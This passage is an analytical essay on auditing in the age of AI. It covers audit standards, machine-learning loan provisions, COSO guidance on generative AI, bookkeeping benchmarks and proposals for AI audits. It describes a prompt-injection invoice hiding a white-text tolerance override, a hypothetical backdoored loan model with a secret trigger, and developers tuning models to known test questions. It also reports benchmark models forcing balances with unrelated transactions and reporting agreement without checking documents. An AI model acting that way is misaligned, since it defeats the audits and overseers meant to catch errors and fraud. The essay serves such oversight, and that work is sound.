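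Inspectors may have a similar bias. In an experiment by Scott Emett and colleagues (2023), professional audit reviewers rated work done with data analysis as lower in quality than traditional work that gave the same assurance, apparently because it involved less effort. Firms seem to expect this. In surveys that the PCAOB cites, some auditors hesitated to use data analysis because they did not know how regulators would view it, and some also ran the traditional tests. Few respondents to a Canadian survey saw regulation as an obstacle, so the problem may vary by country.

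Inspectors' doubts are partly justified. PCAOB inspections found that some auditors had not properly evaluated the company's data or some of the items that their analysis had identified. If a ledger is incomplete, an analysis of every entry in it will still miss whatever was left out, as the list of overdue debts missed Southern.

### The international standards

Most countries outside the United States base their auditing rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 315 (Revised 2019), which took effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2021, covers how auditors identify risks. Under this standard, they work outwards from the controls that matter. At the manufacturer, the auditor starts with the invoice match and identifies the purchasing program and the database behind it. He asks what could go wrong there, such as someone changing the tolerance or editing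 a supplier's record directly. He then identifies the general IT controls that address those risks, evaluates their design and confirms that the company has put them into use.

An auditor does not have to test whether the controls worked all year unless he intends to rely on them or cannot get enough evidence in other ways. But he cannot skip examining the controls by planning to test every transaction. This makes sense, because the transactions come from the same database that the controls cover.

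The existing standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, says that examining every item can be worthwhile when a computer performs a repetitive calculation. In October 2022 the international standard-setter proposed a revision under which auditors would judge all information, whatever its source, by the same qualities, including accuracy, completeness, authenticity and bias. The standard-setter then decided to rework the revision together with the standards on responding to risks and on analytical procedures. The existing ISA 500 has therefore remained in force, and it has no detailed rules for handling a list of 20,000 flagged transactions.

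In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (2025) told the PCAOB that some US audit firms doubted they could comply with the paragraph of the new evidence rules on electronic files from outside sources. The PCAOB issued a policy statement on that paragraph in September 2025.

### AI in the auditor's hands

A language model can read contracts and draft an explanation for each flag, which might make the long list manageable. Suppose an AI tool reviews the 20,000 flags and clears 99% of the innocent entries, but also two of the 18 frauds. The auditor is left with about 216 entries, 16 of them fraudulent, and could investigate them all in a week and a half.

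He cannot easily find the other two. If he checks 300 of the 19,800 cleared entries at random, he has about a 3% chance of finding either one. He could measure the tool better by adding known false entries to a copy of the journal, as Davis's auditors added fictitious employees to a payroll, and counting how many the tool clears.

Firms do not seem to have measured their tools this way. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI in audits, with an example of a possible tool and advice on documenting its use. Its review, released at the same time, found that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that only counts how many teams use a tool cannot tell whether the tool is missing frauds.

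KPMG ran 100 AI agents alongside its human auditors in the audit of a company in the UK's FTSE 250 share index, according to the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Grant Thornton* (2026). KPMG said the agents sometimes asked better questions than its accountants, but a person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulatory requirements with the company's documents. David Gartside of the rival firm Grant Thornton warned that a person who takes over only at the last stage may miss a basic mistake made at the start. Running people and agents in parallel, as KPMG did, guards against this, but a firm that wants to save money will eventually stop duplicating the work.

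Oath CPAs already tests every transaction and charges 25% less than traditional firms, says its chief assurance officer, Christina Ho, in CFO Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*. Ho, a former PCAOB member, wants "machine checking machine" with a human accountable for the result. Her main worries are invented output and people's readiness to accept it. A second machine helps with these problems only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

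Regulators hold the human auditor responsible. The FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, told City AM that the FRC's role was to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. In September 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thought AI could do only part of an auditor's job, though he expected it to make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). An auditor can be held to account for an AI tool's conclusion only if the audit file shows how the tool reached it. PCAOB rules already require enough documentation for an experienced outsider to understand the work and its results, and a risk score alone would hardly meet that requirement.

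The PCAOB has no separate standard for AI, and its 2024 amendments expressly leave the subject out. Its November 2026 agenda (*Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*) lists research on technology and a possible revision of the fraud standard that may take new technology into account. The staff also plans guidance on companies' and auditors' use of "super intelligence", the term that US agencies such as the SEC now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*).

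## 2018 to 2026: models and generative AI in the accounts

Companies also use AI to prepare the accounts that auditors check. Banks use machine-learning models, whose rules come from patterns in past data, to predict which borrowers will default. Other companies have begun to let language models assign account codes to invoices and post entries. The default estimates are the older problem for auditors, who can compare an invoice with an order and a delivery note but have no document to confirm how many borrowers will default next year.

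### A provision for bad loans

Suppose a bank has lent $100,000 to each of 5,000 small businesses, and all the loans have one year left to run. It expects 2% of the borrowers to default and expects to lose 40% of each loan that goes bad. Its provision for losses is

2% × 40% × $500 million = $4 million

If the bank raises the default probability to 2.5%, the provision grows by $1 million and profit before tax falls by the same amount. The loan files are equally consistent with the original probability and the higher one.

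The PCAOB adopted a single standard on auditing estimates, *AS 2501*, in December 2018. It replaced three older standards for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID-19 Environment* (2020). *AS 2501* lets auditors test the company's process, develop their own estimate, use evidence from events after the year end, or combine these approaches. ISA 540 (Revised), the international standard, offers the same three approaches. It was being revised while the PCAOB was working on its own standard, as the Center for Audit Quality (2017) noted in a letter on the draft.

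An auditor who tests the process examines the bank's method, its data and its significant assumptions. The 2% default rate is a significant assumption because a small change in it changes the provision a lot. If the bank's loans defaulted at 2.6% over the last three years, its managers need a good reason for expecting 2%.

An auditor who makes his own estimate may arrive at a range. If he considers 1.5% to 2.5% reasonable, the provision could be between $3 million and $5 million, and managers could add $2 million to profit by moving from the top of the range to the bottom. The standard limits the range to reasonable outcomes. It also directs auditors to look for bias across all the estimates together, since managers can push each one slightly in the same direction. The PCAOB's staff warn in *Audit Focus* that auditors may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence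 that supports it.

Later events are the most objective evidence, but they come slowly. In the two months after the year end, the bank should see about 17 defaults if the true rate is 2% and about 21 if it is 2.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two rates would be much easier to tell apart after a full year, with about 100 defaults against 125, but the auditor has to sign the audit report long before then.

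### When a model supplies the probability

Now suppose a machine-learning model predicts a default probability for each of the 5,000 borrowers, and the predictions average 2%. No manager chose the 2%, so the auditor has nobody to ask for the reasons.

The auditor can still test much of the process. If the bank used to sell its worst loans before they defaulted, and the training file leaves them out, the model has learned from borrowers who were safer than average. The auditor can find this by comparing the file with old ledgers. He can also check the model's predictions for loans that were not in the file, and raise the unemployment rate in the model from 4% to 8% to see whether the provision rises by a believable amount. For a company's most critical estimates, AS 2501 already requires auditors to understand how managers analysed this kind of sensitivity.

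Good predictions for past loans are weaker evidence if those loans all come from calm years. The standard took effect at the end of 2020, when the pandemic had just made recent default rates a poor guide to future ones. It requires auditors to find out why a company changed its method, but does not specify whether a bank's quarterly retraining of a model counts as a change of method.

The auditor's own estimate works better, because he can make it without understanding the model. He might apply past default rates to each type of borrower, much as Davis's auditors wrote a second program from the company's rules. If he gets 2.6%, the provision should be $5.2 million, and the bank has to explain a difference of $1.2 million. But if he uses the bank's data, his figure has the same gaps as the model's.

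An auditor can also compare a model's predictions with later events without knowing how the model works. If last year's model predicted 100 defaults and 130 occurred, chance is an unlikely explanation unless a common shock hit many borrowers at once. However, this tests last year's model, which the bank may have retrained since.

Many banks also use explanation methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a borrower with a 6% default probability, the method might start from the average of 2%, add three percentage points for late payments and add one for a weak industry. This could expose a model that relies on something absurd, such as the loan number, but not the missing loans in the training file, because late payments would still look like a sensible reason.

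Some evidence also suggests that seeing inside a model can make people worse at checking it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions but less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The volunteers were not auditors, and auditors might do better with training. Without evidence that they do, an explanation is more useful to an auditor as a source of questions than as evidence for the $4 million.

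### Bank regulators' guidance on models

From 2011, US bank regulators told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to have each model validated by people with no stake in it and to compare its predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets, far more than the bank in the example has.

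The new guidance covers machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It is also weaker than an enforceable rule, as Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The regulators can still criticise poor risk management that leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, and they plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones (KPMG, 2026).

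Auditors of a listed bank must test the provision under AS 2501, whatever the bank regulators require. But if banks respond to the new guidance by validating their models less, auditors will have less of the banks' own work to examine.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

A language model can read an invoice, choose an account for it, match the payment to a bank statement and post the entry. In February 2026, COSO, whose framework most US companies use to assess their controls, released guidance on such uses (COSO, 2026). *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into eight types by what the AI does.

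| Capability type | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the amount on a supplier's invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Combining the subsidiaries' product codes into one list |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to orders and posting them |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running the month-end reconciliations and assigning follow-up work |
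| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimating which overdue debts customers will pay |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Flagging unusual journal entries |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarising a change in tax rules |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping an accountant write a query in a chat window |

The order matters because an error at one step carries into later steps. If the model reads $1,000 as $10,000 at the first step, every later step can work properly and still produce a false figure.

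For auditors, the most useful part of the guidance is probably its test of whether a company relies on AI. Suppose a language model matches journal entries to their supporting documents. The company relies on the model if a manager approves the entries after looking only at the model's output, but not if an employee repeats the matching herself for all the entries or a sample. A company that relies on the model should document the prompt (the written instructions it gives the model), the settings and the model version. It should also keep evidence of how it chose samples and resolved exceptions.

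The distinction may be hard to maintain. An employee who is supposed to repeat 25 matches can glance at the model's 25 answers and sign off, and the file will look the same as if the employee had repeated them.

Emett and colleagues also describe a failure in accruals, which are expenses that a company records before the invoice arrives. An accounting team used a model to accrue expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model recorded nothing for the months in between. An auditor tracing entries back from the ledger would have missed the gap, and the team noticed it only when investigating differences in the month-end figures.

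The guidance is advice and does not report tests of how well its controls work.

### How well language models keep books

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 test of language models by the New York company Penrose. The models worked through a year of a real business's financial records, closing the books for each month, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. It reported that the best models stayed close to the accountant's figures for the first few months but were more than 15% off by the end of the year. Some models used unrelated transactions to make the balances agree.

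Errors accumulate because each month starts from the balances of the month before. If 1% of the remaining correct balances go wrong each month and nobody fixes them, about 11% are wrong after a year. Penrose tested only one company, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. Each model attempted every task eight times.

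| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, on average | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks completely right in at least one of eight attempts | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks completely right in all eight attempts | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

These scores probably understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks that three earlier models had done badly. The models also could not ask questions, as a junior accountant would. Each task covers a single month end, so the test does not show whether errors still accumulate as they did in 2025. But difficulty alone does not easily explain the gap between the second and third rows, which means that models often got a task right once and wrong the next time.

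One practice task involved a law firm that pays some costs on behalf of clients and should record them as assets. The model found a balance of zero in both the general ledger and the list of these costs, and reported that the two agreed. Both balances were zero because the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of these costs as expenses. The model had not opened the document that would have shown the mistake.

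Models can also record the right account and amount but cite the wrong documents, which makes the audit trail unreliable. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invented invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked for journal entries that cited their sources. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. In a closer study of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stricter instructions about citations made almost no difference.

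Tumpati and colleagues also told three models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models got worse at identifying contradictions the researchers had planted in the documents. A company that rewards a model for making the books balance may therefore get balanced books that hide a problem. The six models were mostly cheaper or older than those in APEX-Accounting, and stronger ones may not show this trade-off.

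*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a September test on crypto-asset transactions, found that the best model scored 77% on average. In the best of three attempts, the models got almost all the amounts right, and most of the remaining mistakes were in the choice of account, which checks that debits equal credits will not find.

### Relying on last year's test

In benchmarking, auditors rely on an earlier test of a program until the program changes. This worked for the manufacturer's invoice match because the program always produced the same result for the same invoice and the company's records would show any change to the program.

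A language model may give different answers for the same invoice even when nobody has changed anything. Suppose it correctly holds a $10,150 invoice for a $10,000 order 98% of the time. An auditor who enters that invoice once will probably see the model hold it. If 400 invoices a year exceed the tolerance, the company will still pay about eight of them. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 successes in a row.

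The company may be able to set the model to give the same answer every time, but a test deck also needs a card for each type of transaction, and nobody can list the types for a language model. The model may hold an invoice with the total at the bottom of the page and pass the same invoice with the total at the top.

If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the check for changes can miss the supplier's updates. The manufacturer's own list of program changes can include everything the manufacturer changed and still omit the most important change, which the supplier made. In one of COSO's cases, a supplier's update to text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The team found the problem in a quarterly check and restored the old version within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, a company could process almost three months of documents before it noticed such a change.

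The prompt creates a further difficulty because it can set a control, as program code does. If the model holds any invoice more than 1% above the order because of a sentence in the prompt, anyone who can edit that sentence can change the control without releasing any code. Emett and colleagues recommend that companies treat prompts like other system settings, with a version history and approval for each change. Such a history would have recorded the change by the programmer who raised the tolerance from 1% to 10%.

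However, approval rules cannot cover the invoice itself. In an attack called prompt injection, a dishonest supplier could add a line in white type stating that the buyer has agreed to a 10% tolerance, and the model might follow it. The control would in effect have changed for that invoice, even though the model and the prompt are the same as when the auditor tested them.

Companies can avoid much of this by limiting what the model does. If it only reads the amount, and ordinary software compares that amount with the order, auditors can still rely on an earlier test of the comparison and need to keep testing only the reading. COSO's guidance also advises companies to consider whether simpler automation would be more reliable.

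### Fixed versions, repeated tests and logs

If a company does use a model to make decisions, it can ask the supplier to keep the same version in place until the company has tested the next one. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so each baseline lasts only for a limited time.

The company can also keep several hundred old invoices with known correct answers and run them through the model every month and after every change. This costs little once the set exists, but staff have to add examples of new layouts and kinds of fraud. They must also decide how many errors to accept. COSO suggests ranges of acceptable performance instead of a pass or fail. At the manufacturer, an error rate of 1% would affect 400 invoices worth about $4 million, more than the $3 million its auditors regard as material, although some of the errors might cancel out.

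COSO also suggests comparing the answers of several models, but Benchek and colleagues found that the three best models failed in very similar ways. In one task, two models from different companies both gave the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole business.

An auditor can use a log of prompts, inputs, outputs and model versions to establish what the system did with a past invoice, but not to confirm that the model used the documents it cited. If the auditor runs the invoice again and gets a different answer, that difference alone does not show whether someone altered the log or the model's output varied between runs.

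### Human approval of thousands of entries

People would have to catch the errors that remain. In COSO's example, a model automatically posts only entries with confidence scores above a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold.

People are poor at finding rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some of the misses may have been hasty key presses, and reading invoices is a different task, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often people miss errors in invoices.

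Suppose the model makes mistakes on 800 of the manufacturer's 40,000 invoices. A clerk who reviews them all must check 160 a day, which is a full-time job at three minutes each. If she misses 30% of the mistakes, 240 remain. Suppose instead that she reviews only 4,000 invoices, selected by confidence score, which include 600 of the mistakes. Mistakes are much more common among these invoices, so she might miss only 16% of them, or 96. Together with the 200 mistakes that the model posted automatically, 296 remain, but she does only a tenth of the work.

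Reviewing the smaller pile is the better use of her time, as long as the confidence score picks out most of the mistakes. A language model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and if the score flags only 400 of the 800 mistakes, about 464 remain. The company therefore has to check a sample of the automatic postings too.

A company could also test how well the clerk catches mistakes by adding known errors to her pile of invoices and removing them before anything reaches the ledger. Airports test screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. An auditor would learn more from the share of planted errors she caught than from her approval of all 4,000 invoices.

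## 2020 to 2026: financial auditing as a model for overseeing AI

Companies that let a language model post invoices have to check its work, and so do their auditors. AI systems also screen job applicants, advise patients and write software, and this work may have no auditor. Since 2020 several groups of researchers have proposed auditing these systems and the companies that build them, partly on the model of financial audits. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to have outside audits from 2028.

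### What researchers wanted to borrow

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that a company's own staff audit an AI system before its release. They cited the history of computer auditing, including Equity Funding and Sarbanes-Oxley, and noted that auditors had been slow to catch up with automation. Their method has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces records, such as a list of the people involved or an analysis of how the system might fail. Raji and colleagues call these records a "transparency trail", which, unlike an accountant's audit trail, leads from a finished system to the decisions that shaped it.

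One of their invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The review shows that the booth may fail for some autistic people, or for people from cultures with different smiling habits. Davis had recommended similar early reviews of accounting systems.

The auditors in this scheme are employees who compare the system with principles their employer chose. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) warned against relying on internal audits alone. It cited Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, although Google said one of them had resigned. WorldCom's internal auditors had a similar weakness, since they reported mainly to Sullivan.

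*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit and inspection schemes in fields from nursing homes to organic food. The auditor could see confidential material in all of them, but auditors of AI often could not, which the paper describes as the most serious weakness of AI auditing. An outside audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, covered the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test the data or the models. The paper recommends a board like the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors, and a register of their reports.

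Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, had more faith in financial auditing. They proposed risk assessments before a system is used, an audit trail like an aircraft's flight recorder, and checks that the system follows local rules. Auditors would apply pass-or-fail rules, and insurers could refuse to cover unaudited systems. Falco and colleagues wrote that people trust audited accounts except in cases of malfeasance and fraud, such as Enron. That is a large exception, because investors most need the audit in those cases. The flight recorder is a better comparison. Falco and colleagues noted that investigators also need witnesses and physical evidence to interpret the recording. Similarly, the subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's fault reports.

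*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models. It treats financial auditing as perhaps the richest source of comparisons, with Enron and Wirecard as warnings. The proposed auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, the models it uses only internally and how its managers make decisions about safety.

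The proposal has four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Level 2 requires access to more confidential material and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Financial audits probably wouldn't qualify for level 4 either, since Satyam and Wirecard deceived their auditors for years.

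Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including AIUC, so they have an interest in the growth of such audits.

### Printouts and black boxes

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 could only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with other kinds of access, which have rough equivalents in 1960s computer audits.

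| Access | What the AI auditor can use | Rough equivalent in Davis's day |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs | Running a test deck without reading about the program |
| White-box | The model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that determine its output) | Reading the program code |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Reading the documentation and the record of program changes |

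Black-box tests can reveal a fault but cannot show that there are no others, just as Davis's error listings could not show that a program had every check it needed. If someone trained a loan-screening model to approve any application containing a secret eight-letter code, an auditor who tried a million of the roughly 209 billion possible codes at random would have about one chance in 209,000 of finding it. An auditor with the training data might notice the code in the examples. One with white-box access could use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that change its answer, which is usually faster than guessing.

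White-box access also lets auditors train a copy of the model further. This can bring back harmful abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler, black-box tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system behaves in practice and works for any type of model. Davis's auditors clocked in fictitious employees for much the same reason. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Davis's test had the same weakness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also accepts that some audits may need more access, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

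The comparison with the 1960s is weakest for white-box access. An auditor could find a dishonest instruction by reading a payroll program's code, but a model's weights contain no written instructions, and Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for interpreting weights are imperfect. Even with full access, an auditor today can only partly audit through a large model.

Accountants' experience is more useful for outside-the-box access. An AI auditor needs to know who changed the training data, who approved the release and whether the tested version is the one in use. Financial auditors have asked similar questions about ordinary programs for decades. They also have experience handling clients' confidential information, and Casper and colleagues suggest copying their confidentiality agreements and letting AI auditors work at the developer's offices.

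### Where an AI audit has less to work with

A financial auditor who doubts a cash balance can ask the bank to confirm it, but no outside institution can confirm that an AI model will refuse to help a hacker. A cloud host's records might reveal a training run that the developer had not declared, but they would not show how the resulting model behaves, so an AI auditor has to test the model.

Accounts mostly describe a past period and measure it in money, so the example manufacturer's auditors can add up the errors they find and compare the total with $3 million. A claim that a model is safe is about its future behaviour, and there is no agreed way to combine different failures, such as a leaked password and a piece of bad medical advice, into one total.

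The model may also change soon after the audit. Benchmarking already works poorly for language models used in accounting, and an audit of a whole AI company would have to cover many such models. If a developer updates its model every month, an audit of the January version gives limited assurance about the other 11 versions that year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would be stricter than Sarbanes-Oxley, under which auditors give an opinion on a company's controls once a year.

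### What governments have adopted

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not a program that matches invoices. The companies that supply and use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

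The duties were to start in August 2026 for most of these systems. An amending law, which the National Law Review summarised in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Most suppliers of systems with the 2027 date may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

Six months is a short minimum. Indian companies must keep their edit logs for eight years. Many subpostmasters did not learn what was wrong with Horizon until years after their shortfalls. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination may need longer than six months to find a lawyer and ask for the records.

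Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement is part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's strictest duties, including the annual audit, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026).

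The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This provides some of the access that *Outsider Oversight* found missing. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor makes recommendations and reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which set out how developers manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls for compliance. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft.

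A first violation of the Act can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the larger fine is only 0.6% of that revenue. If customers and insurers read audit reports, a bad one may therefore worry developers more than the fine.

CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two AI bills in September 2026. SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A June version of AB 1405, summarised by CalMatters, protected whistleblowers at registered firms and allowed the state to investigate violations and remove auditors from the registry. The PCAOB registers auditors too, but it also inspects their files. A regulator that relies on complaints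 will miss a careless audit if nobody outside the firm knows about it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Sarbanes-Oxley relies on all three, but it also has legal penalties and a body that inspects the auditors. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

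### No equivalent of accounting rules

Opponents of the California registry argued that it came too early. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, but her objection has merit. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules, such as when to record a sale. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accounting, but those standards cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence, not how safe a model should be.

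In Illinois, the audit criteria come largely from the developer's own safety framework. Service organisations could similarly choose their own control objectives under SAS 70. A developer is therefore much less likely to fail the audit if it promises only to "consider" certain risks than if it promises to withhold any model that fails a particular test.

The lack of rules is still a weak reason to delay AI audits. In 1933, US law began requiring audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, several years before the accounting profession started to issue formal rules. Audits can also begin with narrow questions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit comparing results by race and gender. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate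 to men's is 0.75. Any competent auditor with the same data will get the same ratio, although it does not show whether the tool selects good employees.

A precise rule can also become outdated. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that fixed standards can do harm when the technology changes quickly, and proposes a permanent board to revise them. Accounting has had such boards for decades, and companies still find transactions that the rules do not cover.

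### When the developer pays

The Illinois auditor is not allowed to have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* cites studies in which this kind of arrangement led to lenient inspections. Car owners who can choose their inspector, for example, tend to choose a lenient one. In a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool instead of the factories they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so the change in who paid them may not explain the whole improvement.

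Defenders of the usual arrangement can point out that listed companies also pay their auditors. PCAOB inspections are meant to counteract this conflict of interest, and *Outsider Oversight* cites evidence that auditors subject to inspection do better work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This protection depends on the quality of the inspector, and some critics suspect that the PCAOB has recently become more lenient.

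AI auditors may depend on their clients even more than accountants do, because there are few large developers. A firm with three equal clients loses a third of its income if one leaves. Having few developers also makes a common pool easier to organise. Few AI audit firms have an established business to protect, so legislators could require random assignment of auditors now with less resistance than they would meet from the large accounting firms.

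### Checking procedures instead of results

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), which described how audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors there often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. This gave organisations a reason to produce procedures and documents that were easy to audit, and the audits reassured the public without establishing whether, for example, a hospital's patients received good care.

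Much of the evidence from accounting supports Power's criticism. For example, managers can sign access reviews without reading them. But his criticism applies more to audits of controls than to substantive tests, such as confirming balances with banks and counting inventory.

The Illinois audit mainly covers controls and compliance. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for its ability to assist cyberattacks. The auditor finds a test plan, results and a manager's approval, all dated before the release. If the test consisted of 50 easy questions, the developer has kept its promise, but the model may still be dangerous. Auditors could find out by writing harder questions and running them on the model. Their ability to do this depends largely on whether the "materials" that developers must provide include the model itself.

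More detailed standards could make this problem worse. *Outsider Oversight* cites research suggesting that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes and use less judgement. The pass-or-fail rules that Falco and colleagues propose carry that risk. For example, a rule requiring 500 questions is simple to check, but a developer can satisfy it by choosing easy questions.

### A log without reasons

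A log may show when a model rejected a loan application but not why. Accounting records often lack reasons too. A purchase order shows who approved 500 pump housings, but an auditor has to ask why the company needed them. If a conventional program issued the order, the auditor can read the program's rules instead.

A language model can explain its decision in words, but Casper and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations tend not to match how the model reached its answer. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, so an auditor cannot rely on that reasoning to supply information missing from a log.

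An investigator can still test a decision by repeating it. Suppose the lender has kept the application and the exact version of the model. The investigator runs the application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with only the applicant's age changed from 61 to 35. If the model rejects it 90 times in the first set and 15 times in the second, age clearly affected the result, whatever explanation the model produced.

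The test is less informative if the model rejects the application equally often in both sets, because the model may still infer the applicant's age from other details, such as 38 years of work experience. The investigator would have to change those details too, and might miss some.

The investigator also needs the model that made the decision. The EU's logging rule does not require a lender to keep old versions of a model, and the supplier may have withdrawn this one by the time the applicant complains.
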